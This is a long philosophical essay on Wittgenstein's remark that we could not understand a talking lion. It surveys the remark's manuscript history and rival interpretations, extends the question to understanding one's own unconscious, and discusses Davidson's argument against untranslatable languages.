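# Wittgenstein's talking lion and whether we could understand our own unconscious processes

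## What did Wittgenstein write about the lion, and what does it have to do with one's own mind?

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) was an Austrian philosopher who did much of his work at Cambridge. In his later writings he examined the ordinary use of words such as "mean", "understand", "think" and "pain", and argued against the idea that these words name hidden events inside a person. The papers he left at his death included a one-sentence remark about a lion: "Wenn ein Löwe sprechen könnte, wir könnten ihn nicht verstehn." Elizabeth Anscombe, one of his literary executors, translated it in the first English edition of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) as "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." P. M. S. Hacker and Joachim Schulte revised her translation for the fourth edition (2009) to "If a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it."

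Wittgenstein's sentence about the lion is among his most quoted and, in the view of Sandis (2025) in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, among his least understood. Its pronoun *ihn* can be translated as "him" or "it", since the German word for lion is masculine, but that choice matters less than what the pronoun refers to. Wittgenstein wrote that we could not understand the lion, rather than its language, a point that Schroeder (2018) stresses in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*.

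Wittgenstein's remark has led to two questions. The first is whether it is true and, if so, what would keep us from understanding a creature whose words we knew. The second is whether something similar holds within one person, so that someone could have their unconscious processes open to their conscious mind and still not understand them. The remark as printed concerns only understanding others, and later writers applied it to one's own unconscious.

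Wittgenstein never published the remark. Anscombe and her fellow executor Rush Rhees found it in a typescript among his papers and printed the typescript as "Part II" of the *Philosophical Investigations*. Hacker and Schulte dropped that label because they knew of no written evidence that Wittgenstein meant the material for the book. They kept the title *Philosophical Investigations* (PI) for what had been Part I, named the rest "Philosophy of Psychology: A Fragment" (PPF) and numbered its remarks, so the lion remark is now PPF §327. Most of the fragment comes from manuscripts he wrote between October 1948 and the spring of 1949. He compiled the selection and had it typed around the end of June 1949, less than two years before he died.

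This history matters because interpreters rely heavily on the remarks surrounding the lion remark. Hacker and Schulte describe the fragment as work in progress. They do not know how far the order of the loose sheets is Wittgenstein's own, and they think that either he or his editors gave up arranging the long section in which the lion appears. An argument from context is therefore weaker here than it would be in PI. The drafts partly make up for this, since Wittgenstein at least seems to have deliberately put the lion remark directly after PPF §326 in the later selection. Schroeder reports that in the manuscript MS 137, a bracketed note just before the lion remark refers to another remark, which the lion remark is meant to clarify.

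### The remarks before the lion

In the pages leading up to the lion, Wittgenstein questions a picture of the mind that comes naturally to most people. In this picture, thoughts and feelings go on in a sort of inner room, where their owner sees them directly and everyone else has to guess from outside. In PPF §316, he asks whether people who could always read each other's silent soliloquies by watching the larynx would still be inclined to talk of complete seclusion. In §317, he imagines talking to himself out loud in a language that nobody present understands. His thoughts would then be hidden from the others because they didn't know the language, not because the thoughts were in an inner room.

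Wittgenstein begins PPF §323 with a remark in quotation marks, something a person might want to say: "What is internal is hidden from us." He answers that the future is also hidden from us, and asks whether an astronomer thinks of it that way when calculating an eclipse. Presumably the astronomer does not, since the calculation gives the date of next year's eclipse even though nobody has seen it. So being unable to see something doesn't show that we can't know about it.

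In §324 Wittgenstein writes that when he sees someone writhing in pain "with evident cause", he does not think that the person's feelings are nevertheless hidden from him. A sceptic could reply that the sufferer might be acting, and the remark does not refute this. It is a reminder that such doubt does not normally arise in a case like this, so anyone who insists on it should explain what prompted it.

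Wittgenstein has been arguing against mystery up to this point, but in PPF §325 he writes that although people are sometimes transparent to us, one human being can also be "a complete enigma to another". A traveller learns this in a strange country with entirely strange traditions, even after mastering its language. The English version reads "We can't find our feet with them"; the German more literally means that we cannot find ourselves in them. Wittgenstein adds in brackets that this is not because we don't know what these people are saying to themselves. In a note of July 1948 that Schroeder quotes, he gave a less exotic example, Englishwomen as they appear to Europeans. He had by then been back in Cambridge, on and off, for nearly twenty years, so vocabulary was probably not the obstacle.

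A baffled traveller is likely to say "I can't know what is going on in him". In §326, Wittgenstein calls this sentence "above all, a picture". It convincingly expresses a conviction but does not give the reasons for it. Schroeder compares it to calling something a closed book. A person who says that about a colleague reports a failure to understand but does not explain it.

The lion appears next, in a separate remark that Wittgenstein leaves without comment. If we failed to understand others only because their thoughts were hidden, we should be able to understand a creature that put its thoughts into words. Wittgenstein's lion does this, and we still don't understand it. Commentators disagree about why, and some take the remark to be about the lion's language after all, but a passage in MS 137 fits the reading suggested by the context well. There Wittgenstein follows the lion with the comment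 that someone might "express everything that is 'within him'" and that we still would not necessarily understand him. He then describes such a person, who gets angry where we see no reason for it and stays unmoved by what excites us. In another notebook, MS 167, he wrote that a certain kind of behaviour makes the lion enigmatic to us, which again places the difficulty somewhere other than in the words.

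### Forms of life and the private diary

Wittgenstein's term *form of life* helps describe what the traveller lacks, though he doesn't use it in PPF §§323–327. A form of life is the shared activities, reactions and purposes within which words have their use. In PI §241 an imagined opponent accuses him of letting human agreement decide what is true. Wittgenstein replies that human beings say what is true or false, and that they agree in their language, which is "agreement not in opinions, but rather in form of life".

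Wittgenstein illustrates this with measurement in PI §242. Two people who disagree about the length of a table can settle the matter with a tape. If tapes gave a different result every time, there would be no practice of measuring, and no disagreement about lengths either, because a certain constancy in the results is part of what we call "measuring". The same goes for colours. Wittgenstein asks what right we would have to treat people's words as our colour words if one man called a flower red, another called it blue, and they differed like this in all their judgements. In the same part of *Philosophical Investigations* he calls forms of life "the given", meaning what has to be accepted.

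Wittgenstein applied a similar thought to animals. In PI §250 he says that a dog might learn to howl on particular occasions as if it were in pain, but that this would not be real simulation because "the right surroundings" would be missing. He does not list these surroundings, but presumably they include having something to gain from sympathy and the possibility of being exposed as a fraud.

The lion's talk, however odd, is public, because others can hear it and try to learn it. In PI §§243–271 Wittgenstein considers a language that is private because its words refer to something only the speaker can know. He imagines keeping a diary in which he writes "S" on each day that a certain sensation comes. He cannot define "S" in words, so he concentrates on the sensation and resolves to call it "S". When a sensation comes later and he writes "S" again, he can check the entry only against his impression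 that the sensation is the same as before. Wittgenstein concludes that "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", which leaves no room to talk of correctness. Some readers take this for a worry about bad memory, which would threaten public words just as much. Defenders of the argument answer that even a diarist with a perfect memory would have nothing that counted as getting "S" wrong. In PI §270 the diarist discovers that his blood pressure rises whenever he has the sensation, so "S" gains a use, since he can now report a rise without an instrument.

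This *private language argument* applies to one's own mind as well as to other people's. If it is sound, labelling something one notices by introspection does not by itself give the label a meaning.

### Understanding a sentence and understanding a person

A woman tells her cousin, "I'm not going to the funeral." The cousin understands the sentence well enough to translate it, pass it on, or take her name off the list for lunch. Whether he understands *her* is a separate matter, and hearing her say more may or may not help. PPF §325 depends on this distinction, since it describes a traveller who knows the language but doesn't understand the people.

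In MS 137, Wittgenstein considers whether being able to predict a person is enough to understand them. He suggests that after some experience we might come to know how the stranger will react and still "not be able to follow him". Schroeder illustrates this with a Monty Python sketch about a shop assistant who puts a bag over his head whenever anybody says "mattress". His colleagues know exactly when he will do it and how to get the bag off again, but his behaviour remains incomprehensible.

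Seeing a person's reasons is a better candidate for what it means to understand them. We understand what people do when it seems sensible given their aims, and we fail to understand the drinker who knows that a fourth glass will ruin tomorrow and pours it anyway. But Schroeder thinks that this too leaves something out. The Englishwomen who puzzled Wittgenstein were presumably neither erratic nor irrational, but he could not get on with them as he did with other people. Similarly, someone who does not share another's sense of humour may recognise a joke but be unable to play along. In this most demanding sense, understanding someone means being able to imagine doing the same oneself, which requires some common ground in taste and moral attitude.

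One might object that this is really sympathy, and that an anthropologist can understand a custom perfectly well while finding it repellent. The objection has some force against the demanding sense of understanding, but it doesn't affect the main distinction, because the anthropologist also has to do more than translate.

### The question turned inward

Wittgenstein's views about the mind complicate the question of whether we could understand our own. "I can know what someone else is thinking, not what I am thinking", he wrote in PPF §315. He reserved the word "know" for cases in which a person could also suppose something, or satisfy themselves that it is so. People normally just say what they are consciously thinking, without having to find it out. On this view, people do not observe their own conscious thoughts, so there is no observation that could fail.

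With an unconscious wish, by contrast, a person can be in doubt, look for evidence and get it wrong. Wittgenstein touches on the subject in PPF §282, where he allows in brackets that an experience someone has while speaking might inform a psychologist about an "unconscious" intention. The quotation marks are his, and he does not pursue the idea there. Later writers, including the Slovenian philosopher Mladen Dolar, applied the lion remark to the unconscious, asking whether a person could understand their own unconscious processes if these were open to view.

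*Introspection* here means whatever way a person can tell what is in their own mind that is not available to others. This definition deliberately leaves open whether introspection resembles looking, as the picture of the inner room suggests. An *unconscious state* is a belief, wish or emotion that a person has but cannot directly voice as their own. For example, a son may resent his father, and his sister may see it in the birthdays he forgets and the short phone calls. He can say "I resent him" only as a report of her theory.

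A *subpersonal process* is information processing that psychologists ascribe to a part of the mind or brain and not to the person. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction in 1969. For instance, the early visual system computes depth from small differences between the images in the two eyes, while the person just sees that the cup is in front of the lamp. If the son's unconscious resentment were exposed, it would be his own attitude, which he could admit or be ashamed of. The comparison of two retinal images is not anyone's attitude, and understanding it would be more like understanding a gearbox. An answer that is right for unconscious states may therefore be wrong for subpersonal processes.

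People can also fail to know their own processing in different ways.

*Lack of access* means that no information about the process reaches the part of the mind that produces reports. Wittgenstein gives a good example in PPF §57, although he uses it for another purpose. Someone hears a sound from the left and looks that way. They may be able to tell the direction only because the sound affects one ear more strongly than the other, but they don't feel this difference in their ears. If asked how they knew, they can only repeat that the sound came from the left.

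With *lack of a readable form*, something reaches the reporting part of the mind, but in a form that it cannot use as a thought, image or sentence. Suppose a woman pulls her front door shut and feels uneasy enough to stay standing on the step, but cannot say what the feeling is about. At the corner she remembers that she has left the stove on. A strict critic might call this lack of access with a side effect, because the memory of the stove stayed out of reach and only the unease reached her. The right description depends on whether the unease already carried some information about the stove or was merely caused by the memory, which can be very hard to tell by introspection.

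With *lack of understanding*, the content is available to the person, who can state it but cannot make sense of it. Suppose a man knows he is angry that his brother is getting married, and says so without prompting. He likes the bride, has no wish to marry and loses nothing by the wedding, so he has no idea why he is angry. He is like the onlooker in MS 137 who sees someone get angry for no visible reason, except that the anger is his own.

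Laying an unconscious process open would by definition give us access to it, and putting it into words would give it a form we could read, but we might still not understand it. Wittgenstein gives some reason for this doubt in PPF §284, where he writes that God, had he looked into our minds, could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. Schroeder explains that the answer is not among the words and images that pass through a speaker's head, so God's failure to find it there is no limit on his knowledge. Someone who says "Let's play chess" does not run through the rules in the few seconds the suggestion takes, yet can say afterwards which version of the game he meant. Any picture that did come to mind would be like an illustration to a story, of little use to someone who did not know the story. Wittgenstein was writing about ordinary conscious speech and did not claim that the point applies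 to unconscious states. If it does, a person could see everything passing through their own mind and still not know what it was about.

Wittgenstein's lion puts its thoughts into sentences, so it can illustrate only a lack of understanding. An unconscious process that a person never reports, or reports only as unease on a doorstep, is closer to a lion that cannot talk, which his remark does not cover.

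## Why would we fail to understand a lion that could talk?

Philosophers disagree about whether the difficulty lies in the habits of lions, the noises a lion could make, the language those noises would form, or the life the lion leads. Schroeder thinks most of them made the same mistake of treating the lion remark as an aphorism that has to make sense alone. In his view, the surrounding remarks and Wittgenstein's drafts make its point fairly clear. His criticisms of rival readings are probably right, but the drafts also contain a passage that fits poorly with his own reading.

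### Zoologists and the lion

Some zoologists have read the lion remark literally, as a claim about an animal, and objected to it. Schroeder cites the American zoologist Marc Bekoff's view that cats' communications are perfectly understandable. Sandis quotes a similar complaint, that Wittgenstein might have agreed if he "had gotten off his couch and actually watched animals".

This is a fair observation about lions. Most people watching a lion stand over a carcass can tell that he wants the hyenas to keep away. But Wittgenstein might not have denied it. Zoologists work out what a roar is for by noting what lions do before and after it, and he recommended much the same method for people. In PI §206, an explorer arrives in a country whose language he does not know at all and has to decide when the people are giving orders, obeying or rebelling. Wittgenstein answers that shared human behaviour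 is the "system of reference" for interpreting their language.

Schroeder also repeats Sandis's comparison that Wittgenstein was no more interested in lions than the American philosopher Thomas Nagel was in bats when he asked what it is like to be one. Anyone who finds lions easy to understand can substitute a creature they find strange. A critic might reply that this makes the remark impossible to refute, because any animal that zoologists come to understand can be replaced with another. That would be a serious fault in a generalisation about animals, but it matters much less if the lion is an example, because an example needs only one creature whose behaviour baffles us.

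### The lion's noises and the lion's language

Gordon Baker and P. M. S. Hacker offered a different explanation in their 1985 commentary on the *Investigations*, arguing that noises count as speech only when they have a place in a suitable pattern of behaviour. A sound counts as an order, for example, because somebody has the standing to give it and others can obey, refuse or grumble. In *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, Sandis (2015) quotes a manuscript in which Wittgenstein makes a similar point about the explorer, who can learn to understand the foreign language only through its connections with the rest of the people's lives. According to Baker and Hacker, any form of life open to lions is "too far removed from ours" for their noises to count as speech, so the talking lions of children's stories are only people with manes and tails.

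This may well be true of lions. Wittgenstein raises a similar doubt in PPF §1, where he asks whether a dog that believes its master is at the door could also believe its master will come the day after tomorrow. It is hard to think of anything a dog could do to express the second belief without a language and some way of counting days.

The proposal fits the wording of the lion remark poorly, though. Schroeder points out that we often say sensible things by starting from an impossibility. "If I were you, I would stop smoking" is good advice, and it would be silly to reply that one person cannot be another. Someone explaining that time travel is impossible might compare a time traveller to a married bachelor. They would hardly say that a time traveller would be unable to reach the eighteenth century, which sounds like a remark about the machine's range. "We could not understand him" is like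 that remark, because it describes a further failure after we have supposed that the lion can talk.

The fairy tale creates a further problem for Baker and Hacker. The children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books understand the lion Aslan with little difficulty. If every talking lion we can imagine is a human in disguise, we would understand it, and Wittgenstein's sentence would be false.

Hacker revised the commentary in 2009 and kept the sentence about lions. As Sandis notes, he changed "common behaviour" to "shared behaviour" throughout, to make it clearer that what people share includes the customs of a particular tribe as well as human nature. But outsiders can come to share a tribe's customs by living with it, so it is less clear why nobody could do the same with lions, since both we and lions already eat, mate and defend our young.

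On Hans-Johann Glock's charitable reading in *A Wittgenstein Dictionary* (1996), lions might have a language of complex growls and roars, but we could never learn it because their behaviour is so alien to us. Glock thinks that learning a foreign language requires shared patterns of behaviour rather than shared beliefs, and that these patterns depend on having similar senses, needs and emotions. He adds that we would presumably be at a loss with spherical Martians.

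Against this, Schroeder repeats that Wittgenstein wrote of understanding the lion, not its language. He also appeals to PI §207, where Wittgenstein imagines people who carry on ordinary human activities while making sounds that seem to be an articulate language. We can understand what they do, but we cannot learn their language, because the sounds have no regular connection with their actions. The sounds do play some role, since gagging one of these people throws his actions into confusion, but Wittgenstein says there is not enough regularity for us to call it "language". Schroeder infers that Wittgenstein would not have called anything a language if we could never learn to understand it, and so cannot have credited the lion with one.

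The inference goes a little too far. The sounds in §207 are not a language because they are irregular, and our inability to learn them is only a result of that. Glock's lion could growl with perfect regularity, using one growl for a zebra that is limping and another for a zebra that will be limping by evening. We might still never learn the difference, because we cannot see what the lion sees. To rule this out, we would need a separate argument that a language we could never translate is not a language, such as the one the American philosopher Donald Davidson later gave.

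Wittgenstein's own example of the traveller is a better reason for doubting Glock's reading, since the traveller has mastered the country's language and still does not understand its people. A much earlier note, which the Wittgenstein Project's *Vermischte Bemerkungen*, a collection of his miscellaneous remarks, dates to 1914, also supports this doubt. Wittgenstein wrote that we are inclined to take a Chinese person's speech for inarticulate gurgling, while someone who knows Chinese recognises the language in it. Similarly, he often could not recognise the human being in a person. The note is about this failure to recognise the human being, and the failure to recognise a language serves only as a comparison. Wittgenstein wrote it more than thirty years before the remark about the lion, so it proves little, but it shows that he distinguished the two failures from early on.

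### Years among the lions

Baker, Hacker and Glock all say we would fail to understand the lion because of its form of life. Hacker finds the expression "form of life" only three times in the *Philosophical Investigations*, in §§19, 23 and 241. The lion remark does not use it, so a reading that relies on it needs support from elsewhere.

The Canadian philosopher Steven Burns argued in 1994 that we might fail to understand the lion even if we knew its vocabulary. He compares expressing a thought with whistling a tune with the right expression. A listener with a good ear can tell someone who has mastered the tune from a mimic by fine shades in the performance, without looking into anybody's mind. People acquire this kind of mastery among others who correct and encourage them, so a lion that talks must have other lions to talk to. It will have mastered expressions whose point depends on a way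 of life quite foreign to ours. Burns thinks it would take years to build the shared practices that normal understanding needs. He sees the lion as an extreme case of a common difficulty, such as a husband's inability to understand fully what pregnancy is like for his wife.

Burns learned from his teacher, the British philosopher Peter Winch, how understanding of this kind might grow. In 1964 Winch disagreed with Alasdair MacIntyre about a people who each carry a small piece of wood in which they believe their soul resides. Those who lose it anoint themselves as though for burial. MacIntyre knew what these people said and did, but he found the belief thoroughly incoherent. Winch proposed looking for something similar in our own lives. In Burns's version of the comparison, someone who loses an engagement ring that is also a family heirloom may well be mortified and want to make amends, and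 nobody thinks them irrational. The comparison gives an outsider somewhere to start, because the anointing now resembles a reaction he could have himself, although it does not show that a soul can be in a piece of wood.

In his notes on *The Golden Bough*, James Frazer's study of magic and religion, Wittgenstein complained that Frazer explained the ritual killing of the priest-king at Nemi only in a way that would seem plausible to people who think as Frazer does. Someone could object to Winch's comparison with the ring on the same grounds, since it may make the custom intelligible by turning it into one of ours. In his defence, Winch compares two reactions to a loss, while Frazer credits the people of Nemi with a false theory about where the king's soul goes.

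A more direct objection to Burns is that his lion is one we could understand in time, whereas Wittgenstein wrote that we *could not* understand the lion. Even a long time may not be enough to understand someone. Sandis tells of Frank Linderman, who had studied Native Americans for more than forty years and was still reluctant to say he knew much about them. One of them, the chief Plenty Coups, said that after the buffalo went away "nothing happened". The words are ordinary, but the philosopher Jonathan Lear, who wrote a book about them, could not say with confidence what Plenty Coups meant.

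### The drafts

Schroeder draws on the MS 167 draft, in which the lion becomes an enigma (*Rätsel*) to us through a certain kind of behaviour. Wittgenstein used the same German word in PPF §325 for a human being who baffles another, so the draft links the lion to the people of the strange country. If the lion *becomes* an enigma through *certain* behaviour, it need not baffle us in everything it does, which Bekoff could accept.

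A fuller draft of the lion remark is in MS 137. It probably dates from November 1948 or soon after, because *A Selection of a Selection* (Westergaard, 2026) quotes an entry from a few pages earlier in the manuscript that is dated 9 November 1948.

*Last Writings on the Philosophy of Psychology* prints this draft as §190 of its first volume, followed by the comment on someone who expresses everything within him (§191) and the description of his puzzling anger (§192). Schroeder relies heavily on this sequence, and it does seem to be the best evidence there is. With the words "even if someone", Wittgenstein moves directly from the lion to a person who holds nothing back. That is a natural way to continue if he gave the lion speech in order to bring out what was inside it, but an odd one if the trouble had been that its growls were not speech, or that nobody could learn them.

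Schroeder calls the lion remark a variant of the one about God in PPF §284. God looks into our minds and the lion tells us everything in its own, but neither leads to understanding. The preceding remark, PPF §283, helps to explain why. Wittgenstein supposes that two people both thought of a certain man and that each silently said the same words to himself. He suggests that even these words would be "only a germ", because they must belong to a language and a context to express the thought of that man. A mental image doesn't settle what someone means either. In Schroeder's example, two people picture an Alsatian when they hear a word, but one takes the word to mean "dog" and the other "Alsatian".

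The parallel between God and the lion is not exact. God fails to find out whom we were speaking of, which is a question about reference, whereas we may know what the lion is referring to and still not see why anyone would act as it does. Both remarks attack the idea that understanding someone means seeing what is inside them, but one could accept either remark without the other.

Philippe de Lara holds that Wittgenstein's sentence about the lion is intentionally ambiguous, and calls it "true, false and nonsensical", depending on the interpretation. The best evidence for this reading is probably that Wittgenstein kept the sentence in his final selection but left out the explanation that had followed it. De Lara's view would at least explain why so many competent readers disagree.

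But a writer can also drop an explanation because other passages now make the point. In the selection, the baffled traveller of §325 and the "picture" of §326 come just before the lion. In PPF §328, immediately after it, Wittgenstein turns to guessing what other people intend and what they will do. The lion is therefore surrounded by remarks on knowing and understanding others. The order looks reliable here as well. G. H. von Wright, another of Wittgenstein's literary executors, pointed out two places where the printed text departs from the order indicated in the manuscript, and neither is near the lion.

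So the drafts count against reading the remark as a claim about zoology or language, and we do not need to suppose that it is deliberately ambiguous. They do not help us choose between Schroeder, Burns and Sandis, who all think we could know what the lion's words mean and still not understand the lion.

### A lion that explains itself

Schroeder illustrates the lion's strangeness with something lions really do. A male that takes over a pride may kill the cubs of the male before him. Schroeder imagines the lion first announcing that he is now going to kill all the male cubs sired by his predecessor. The announcement is clear and sincere, and we can suppose that it includes everything passing through the lion's mind. But hearing it would not make the killing any less strange to someone who already found it strange.

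The example works partly because the lion says no more, but a creature that can talk can also answer questions. In PPF §333, a few remarks after the lion, Wittgenstein says that "Only he knows his motives" expresses the fact that we ask a person what his motives are. Suppose somebody asks the lion why. He replies that a lioness with cubs to nurse will not mate, that a younger male will drive him out in a few years, and that he wants offspring before then. Zoologists give roughly this explanation of why the behaviour evolved, though real lions presumably have no such plan in mind. For the talking lion, it would be his reason, which Schroeder distinguishes from whatever causes him to act. The killing would then make sense as a means to an end, unlike putting a bag over one's head at the word "mattress".

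Wittgenstein allowed that talking can help in this way. Sandis quotes a passage from shortly after §191 about a man who behaves as if complicated thoughts were going on in him. The man then recites his thoughts, the onlooker sees how they lead to his actions, and the man "would cease being a riddle to me". For example, a chess player might mutter her calculations while giving up her queen. Nearby, Wittgenstein mentions how puzzling a dream can be and says that such a riddle need not have a solution. Our sense that something lies hidden may just be a primitive reaction.

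This passage fits poorly with Schroeder's summary of the lion remark, that our understanding would not be helped if the lion could speak. In MS 137, Wittgenstein said only that we would not *necessarily* understand someone who expressed everything, which is a weaker claim and much easier to defend. The famous sentence has no "necessarily", but the qualification comes immediately after the lion remark in the draft, so the sentence is probably an overstatement for effect.

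Fluent talk can also hide how little two creatures understand each other. Sandis recalls a scene from the cartoon *Futurama* in which two aliens watch an episode of *Friends* and laugh at all the jokes. Afterwards, one asks in English why Ross, the largest friend, does not simply eat the other five. Until that question, a human sitting next to them would have had no reason to think the aliens had missed anything.

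### The letter to Sraffa

Sandis takes the lion as the limiting case of a difficulty that people have in understanding one another. Wittgenstein privately found other people extremely hard to understand, which can seem to conflict with his rejection of the idea that other people's minds are hidden from us in general. In PI §246, he says that other people very often know when I am in pain. Sandis argues that these views are compatible because the barrier Wittgenstein complained of depends on who the two people are and how they have lived, whereas the one he denied would have to stand between any two minds.

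Sandis's main evidence is a letter from Wittgenstein to the Italian economist Piero Sraffa, dated 23 August 1949, about two months after Wittgenstein had the selection typed. Sraffa's mother had died in June, and Wittgenstein had not sent his condolences. Sraffa seems to have taken his explanation to mean that he had not written because her death meant nothing to him. Wittgenstein insisted that he had said, "very clumsily", that this was *not* the reason. A missed "not" would explain the misunderstanding if nothing else was involved.

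In the August letter, however, Wittgenstein wrote that to see why some people can hardly understand each other, one has to look beyond the few occasions on which they meet to "the differences of their whole lives". He added in a postscript that people mislead one another by looking so alike. If some looked like elephants and others like cats or fish, nobody would expect them to understand each other. A talking lion would not mislead us in this way, because it looks so different from us.

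Anscombe, who was also Wittgenstein's friend, drew the same distinction between knowing people and understanding them. She supposed that she had known him well, but was "very sure that I did not understand him". Sandis wonders who the "we" in the lion remark are. If people differ as much as elephants and cats, some might get on with a lion better than others, and a lion tamer might do better than a philosopher.

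Private letters are better evidence of how Wittgenstein felt about his friends than of what he meant by a sentence in a typescript. Sandis's way of connecting the two is also a problem. He extends "form of life" to cover a single person's way of living, and he wonders in a note whether the expression is then more of a hindrance than a help. He also reports that Rush Rhees denied that people can converse *because* they already have a common life, and adds that trying to understand someone is itself an attempt to enter their life or bring them into one's own. If so, a lion that talked with us would already have begun to share some of our life, and it would be harder to explain its remaining strangeness by a difference in forms of life.

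In *Wittgenstein's philosophy of others*, Sandis extends the everyday difficulty to understanding ourselves, though the lion remark concerns only others. His 2015 essay gives a good reason to take this extension seriously: if knowing the facts of a life were enough for understanding it, self-understanding would be relatively easy.

### Predicting, making sense and following

Whether the lion remark is true depends on which of Schroeder's three senses of understanding we mean: predicting someone, finding them reasonable, or being able to follow them.

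Like the shop assistant with his bag, a person can be predictable and still puzzling. Suppose that an uncle leaves the table whenever anyone peels an orange. After a few Christmases his nephews know exactly when he will leave, but they have no idea what he has against oranges. If he told them that he had been peeling an orange when he heard of his brother's death, they would understand him, though they would predict him no better than before.

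We can also understand people without being able to predict what they will do. A woman is deciding whether to take a job abroad or stay near her mother, and her friends cannot tell which she will choose, although they would understand either choice. In PPF §329, Wittgenstein notes that other people often cannot predict my actions, while I foresee them in my intention. He adds that my prediction does not rest on the same foundation as theirs. The woman's friends have to go by what they know of her, but she settles the matter by deciding.

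Finding someone's behaviour reasonable takes more than spotting a pattern in it, and when we can't do it, the fault may be ours. Schroeder says that a child finds what people do at the stock exchange incomprehensible, though the traders have their reasons. An adult among talking lions might be in the same position, in which case a patient lion could explain its reasons.

Being able to follow someone is different again. In §198 of *Last Writings*, Wittgenstein writes that to call a man incomprehensible to me means that "I cannot relate to him as to others". Sandis takes "as to others" to imply that someone can be an enigma to me only if I understand some other people. Schroeder connects the remark with the stranger of §192, whose anger and excitement do not match ours. Anger may express moral indignation, and excitement may express delight in a work of art. So we might be unable to follow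 someone who reasons faultlessly if he is outraged by things we find harmless and what we think wonderful bores him. Schroeder therefore makes moral and aesthetic agreement a condition of following people.

Agreement seems too strong a condition for understanding. Sandis observes that a friendship may end because two people understand each other too well, and that in *Pride and Prejudice* people who agree deeply in their opinions completely fail to understand each other. A man who gave up gambling twenty years ago may condemn a gambler more harshly than anyone else does, yet he can understand him perfectly because he remembers the pull. Understanding someone seems to require being able to feel the same attraction or outrage, whether or not one approves of it.

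The lion remark is most plausible if understanding means being able to follow the lion, and even then only for some of what lions do. When a thirsty lion says that he is going down to the river, we can follow him as well as we follow anybody. But when he explains why he is about to kill the cubs, we may grasp every step of the explanation and still find nothing in ourselves like his ease about it. The remark would be false if understanding meant prediction, since zoologists can often predict what lions will do, and doubtful if it meant finding the lion's behaviour reasonable, because a talking lion could give us his reasons.

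The manuscripts leave open whether this could change with time. Burns thought that years of shared practice would help. Wittgenstein was less hopeful about Sraffa, whom he had known for some twenty years. In the August letter, he told Sraffa it was natural that only "an almost complete lack of understanding" should remain between them.

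## Could there be thoughts or a language that we could never understand?

Glock's lions growl in a language that we could never learn. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that we cannot make sense of the idea of such a language, although it seems easy enough to accept. Wittgenstein may or may not have had such a language in mind.

He argued against the claim that different peoples organise experience with different conceptual schemes, or systems of categories, so that the beliefs of one people may have no counterpart among another. He connected schemes with languages. If we can translate a people's language into ours, they share our scheme, so people with a wholly alien scheme would have to speak a language we couldn't translate at all. The usual examples are far from untranslatable. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi and English cannot "be calibrated",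 and then used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

### Davidson's argument

Suppose a lion growls in long, varied sequences and no linguist ever translates them. It is hard to see why we would call the growls speech. Any evidence that we could never interpret them would equally be evidence that there was nothing to interpret. Davidson finds this reasoning tempting but unsatisfactory, because it comes close to simply defining a language as whatever we can translate. He thinks the conclusion is true but wants an argument for it.

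He first argues that speaking requires many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions. A lion that asserts that the river is dry, for example, must intentionally represent itself as believing this. We could hardly attribute such beliefs and intentions to a creature unless we could translate its words.

But a translator who knows only that a speaker holds a certain sentence true knows neither what the sentence means nor what the speaker believes. Davidson gives the example of two people watching a ketch sail past, one of whom says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, and they differ in where the smaller one stands.) The speaker may have misidentified the boat. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more probably uses "yawl" for what his companion calls a ketch. The companion concludes this by assuming that the speaker is right about what is in front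 of him and interpreting the word to fit.

The translator of an unknown language has to make the same assumption about nearly everything. She matches the speaker's sentences with the circumstances in which he accepts them, assuming he is mostly right, and only then can she identify his mistakes. Philosophers call this the *principle of charity*. Davidson thought it was "forced on us" because interpretation cannot begin without it. It follows that she could never discover speakers whose beliefs or concepts were radically different from her own. She would have good reason to reject a translation that made the lions wrong about almost everything, and if no translation made them right about anything, she would have no reason left to credit them with beliefs.

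A patient translator could understand more of what lions say than one might expect. Even if lions had a growl they used only for zebras that would be limping by evening, she could learn what it meant by following the herd until then and seeing which zebras limped.

Baron (2005), in *If a Lion Could Talk, We Could Not Understand Him*, doubts that we can safely apply the principle of charity to lions, because they might care about getting different things right. They might have a word that means a meal for six lions, and use it for either one wildebeest or two antelopes. A translator who usually saw them with wildebeest would write down the wrong meaning. This could happen, but she could correct the entry once she heard the word used for two antelopes. Like Whorf, Baron also easily explains the alien word in English.

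Davidson argues that we cannot make sense of an untranslatable language by defining a language as any system of sentences that fits its speakers' experience, whether or not outsiders can follow it. A theory that fits all possible evidence is a true theory, he says, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He denies that we understand truth apart from translation, relying on a test devised by the Polish logician Alfred Tarski. The test requires a theory of truth for a language to state, for each sentence, the condition under which it is true. A theory for French, for example, would state that "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white. "Snow is white" translates the French sentence, so a theory of this kind depends on translation throughout.

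This is probably the weakest step in Davidson's argument. A Martian logician could write a theory of truth for Martian, in Martian, that meets Tarski's requirement even if no human could read it. Davidson says the test uses translation into a language *we* know, but the Martian could say the same about Martian.

Davidson also considers a chain of translators. Suppose that we can translate much of Saturnian, and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but that we cannot translate Plutonian ourselves. A Saturnian assures us that Plutonian is a language. Davidson answers that we would have to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly. The doubt is reasonable, because the Saturnian could translate Plutonian only into parts of Saturnian that we cannot understand either. But if Saturnians had proved reliable for years on everything we could check, their word would be some evidence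 that Plutonian is a language, even if we could make no use of it.

### What an interpreter has to share

Wittgenstein's explorer in PI §206, like Davidson's translator, has to interpret an unknown language. Both philosophers think that interpretation needs common ground. Davidson looks for it in agreement in belief, and his translator asks which sentences the speakers accept and when. Wittgenstein's explorer relies instead on shared human behaviour, and could start before he had any idea what the people believed.

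The difference matters for lions, because a creature might share some of our behaviour but few of our opinions. Baron reads §206 as Wittgenstein's reason for thinking that we could not understand the lion. Human beings eat, have families and give each other advice, so we can expect speakers of any human language to talk about these things. Lions eat and live in prides, but they probably don't advise one another, and they may do things that are as foreign to us as advice would be to them.

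This seems a better reason to expect patchy understanding than to expect no understanding at all. An explorer among talking lions could begin with their talk about meals and cubs. She might then get stuck on whatever lions do instead of giving advice, and the more of their life this practice touched, the more of their talk it would affect.

### Facts beyond human concepts

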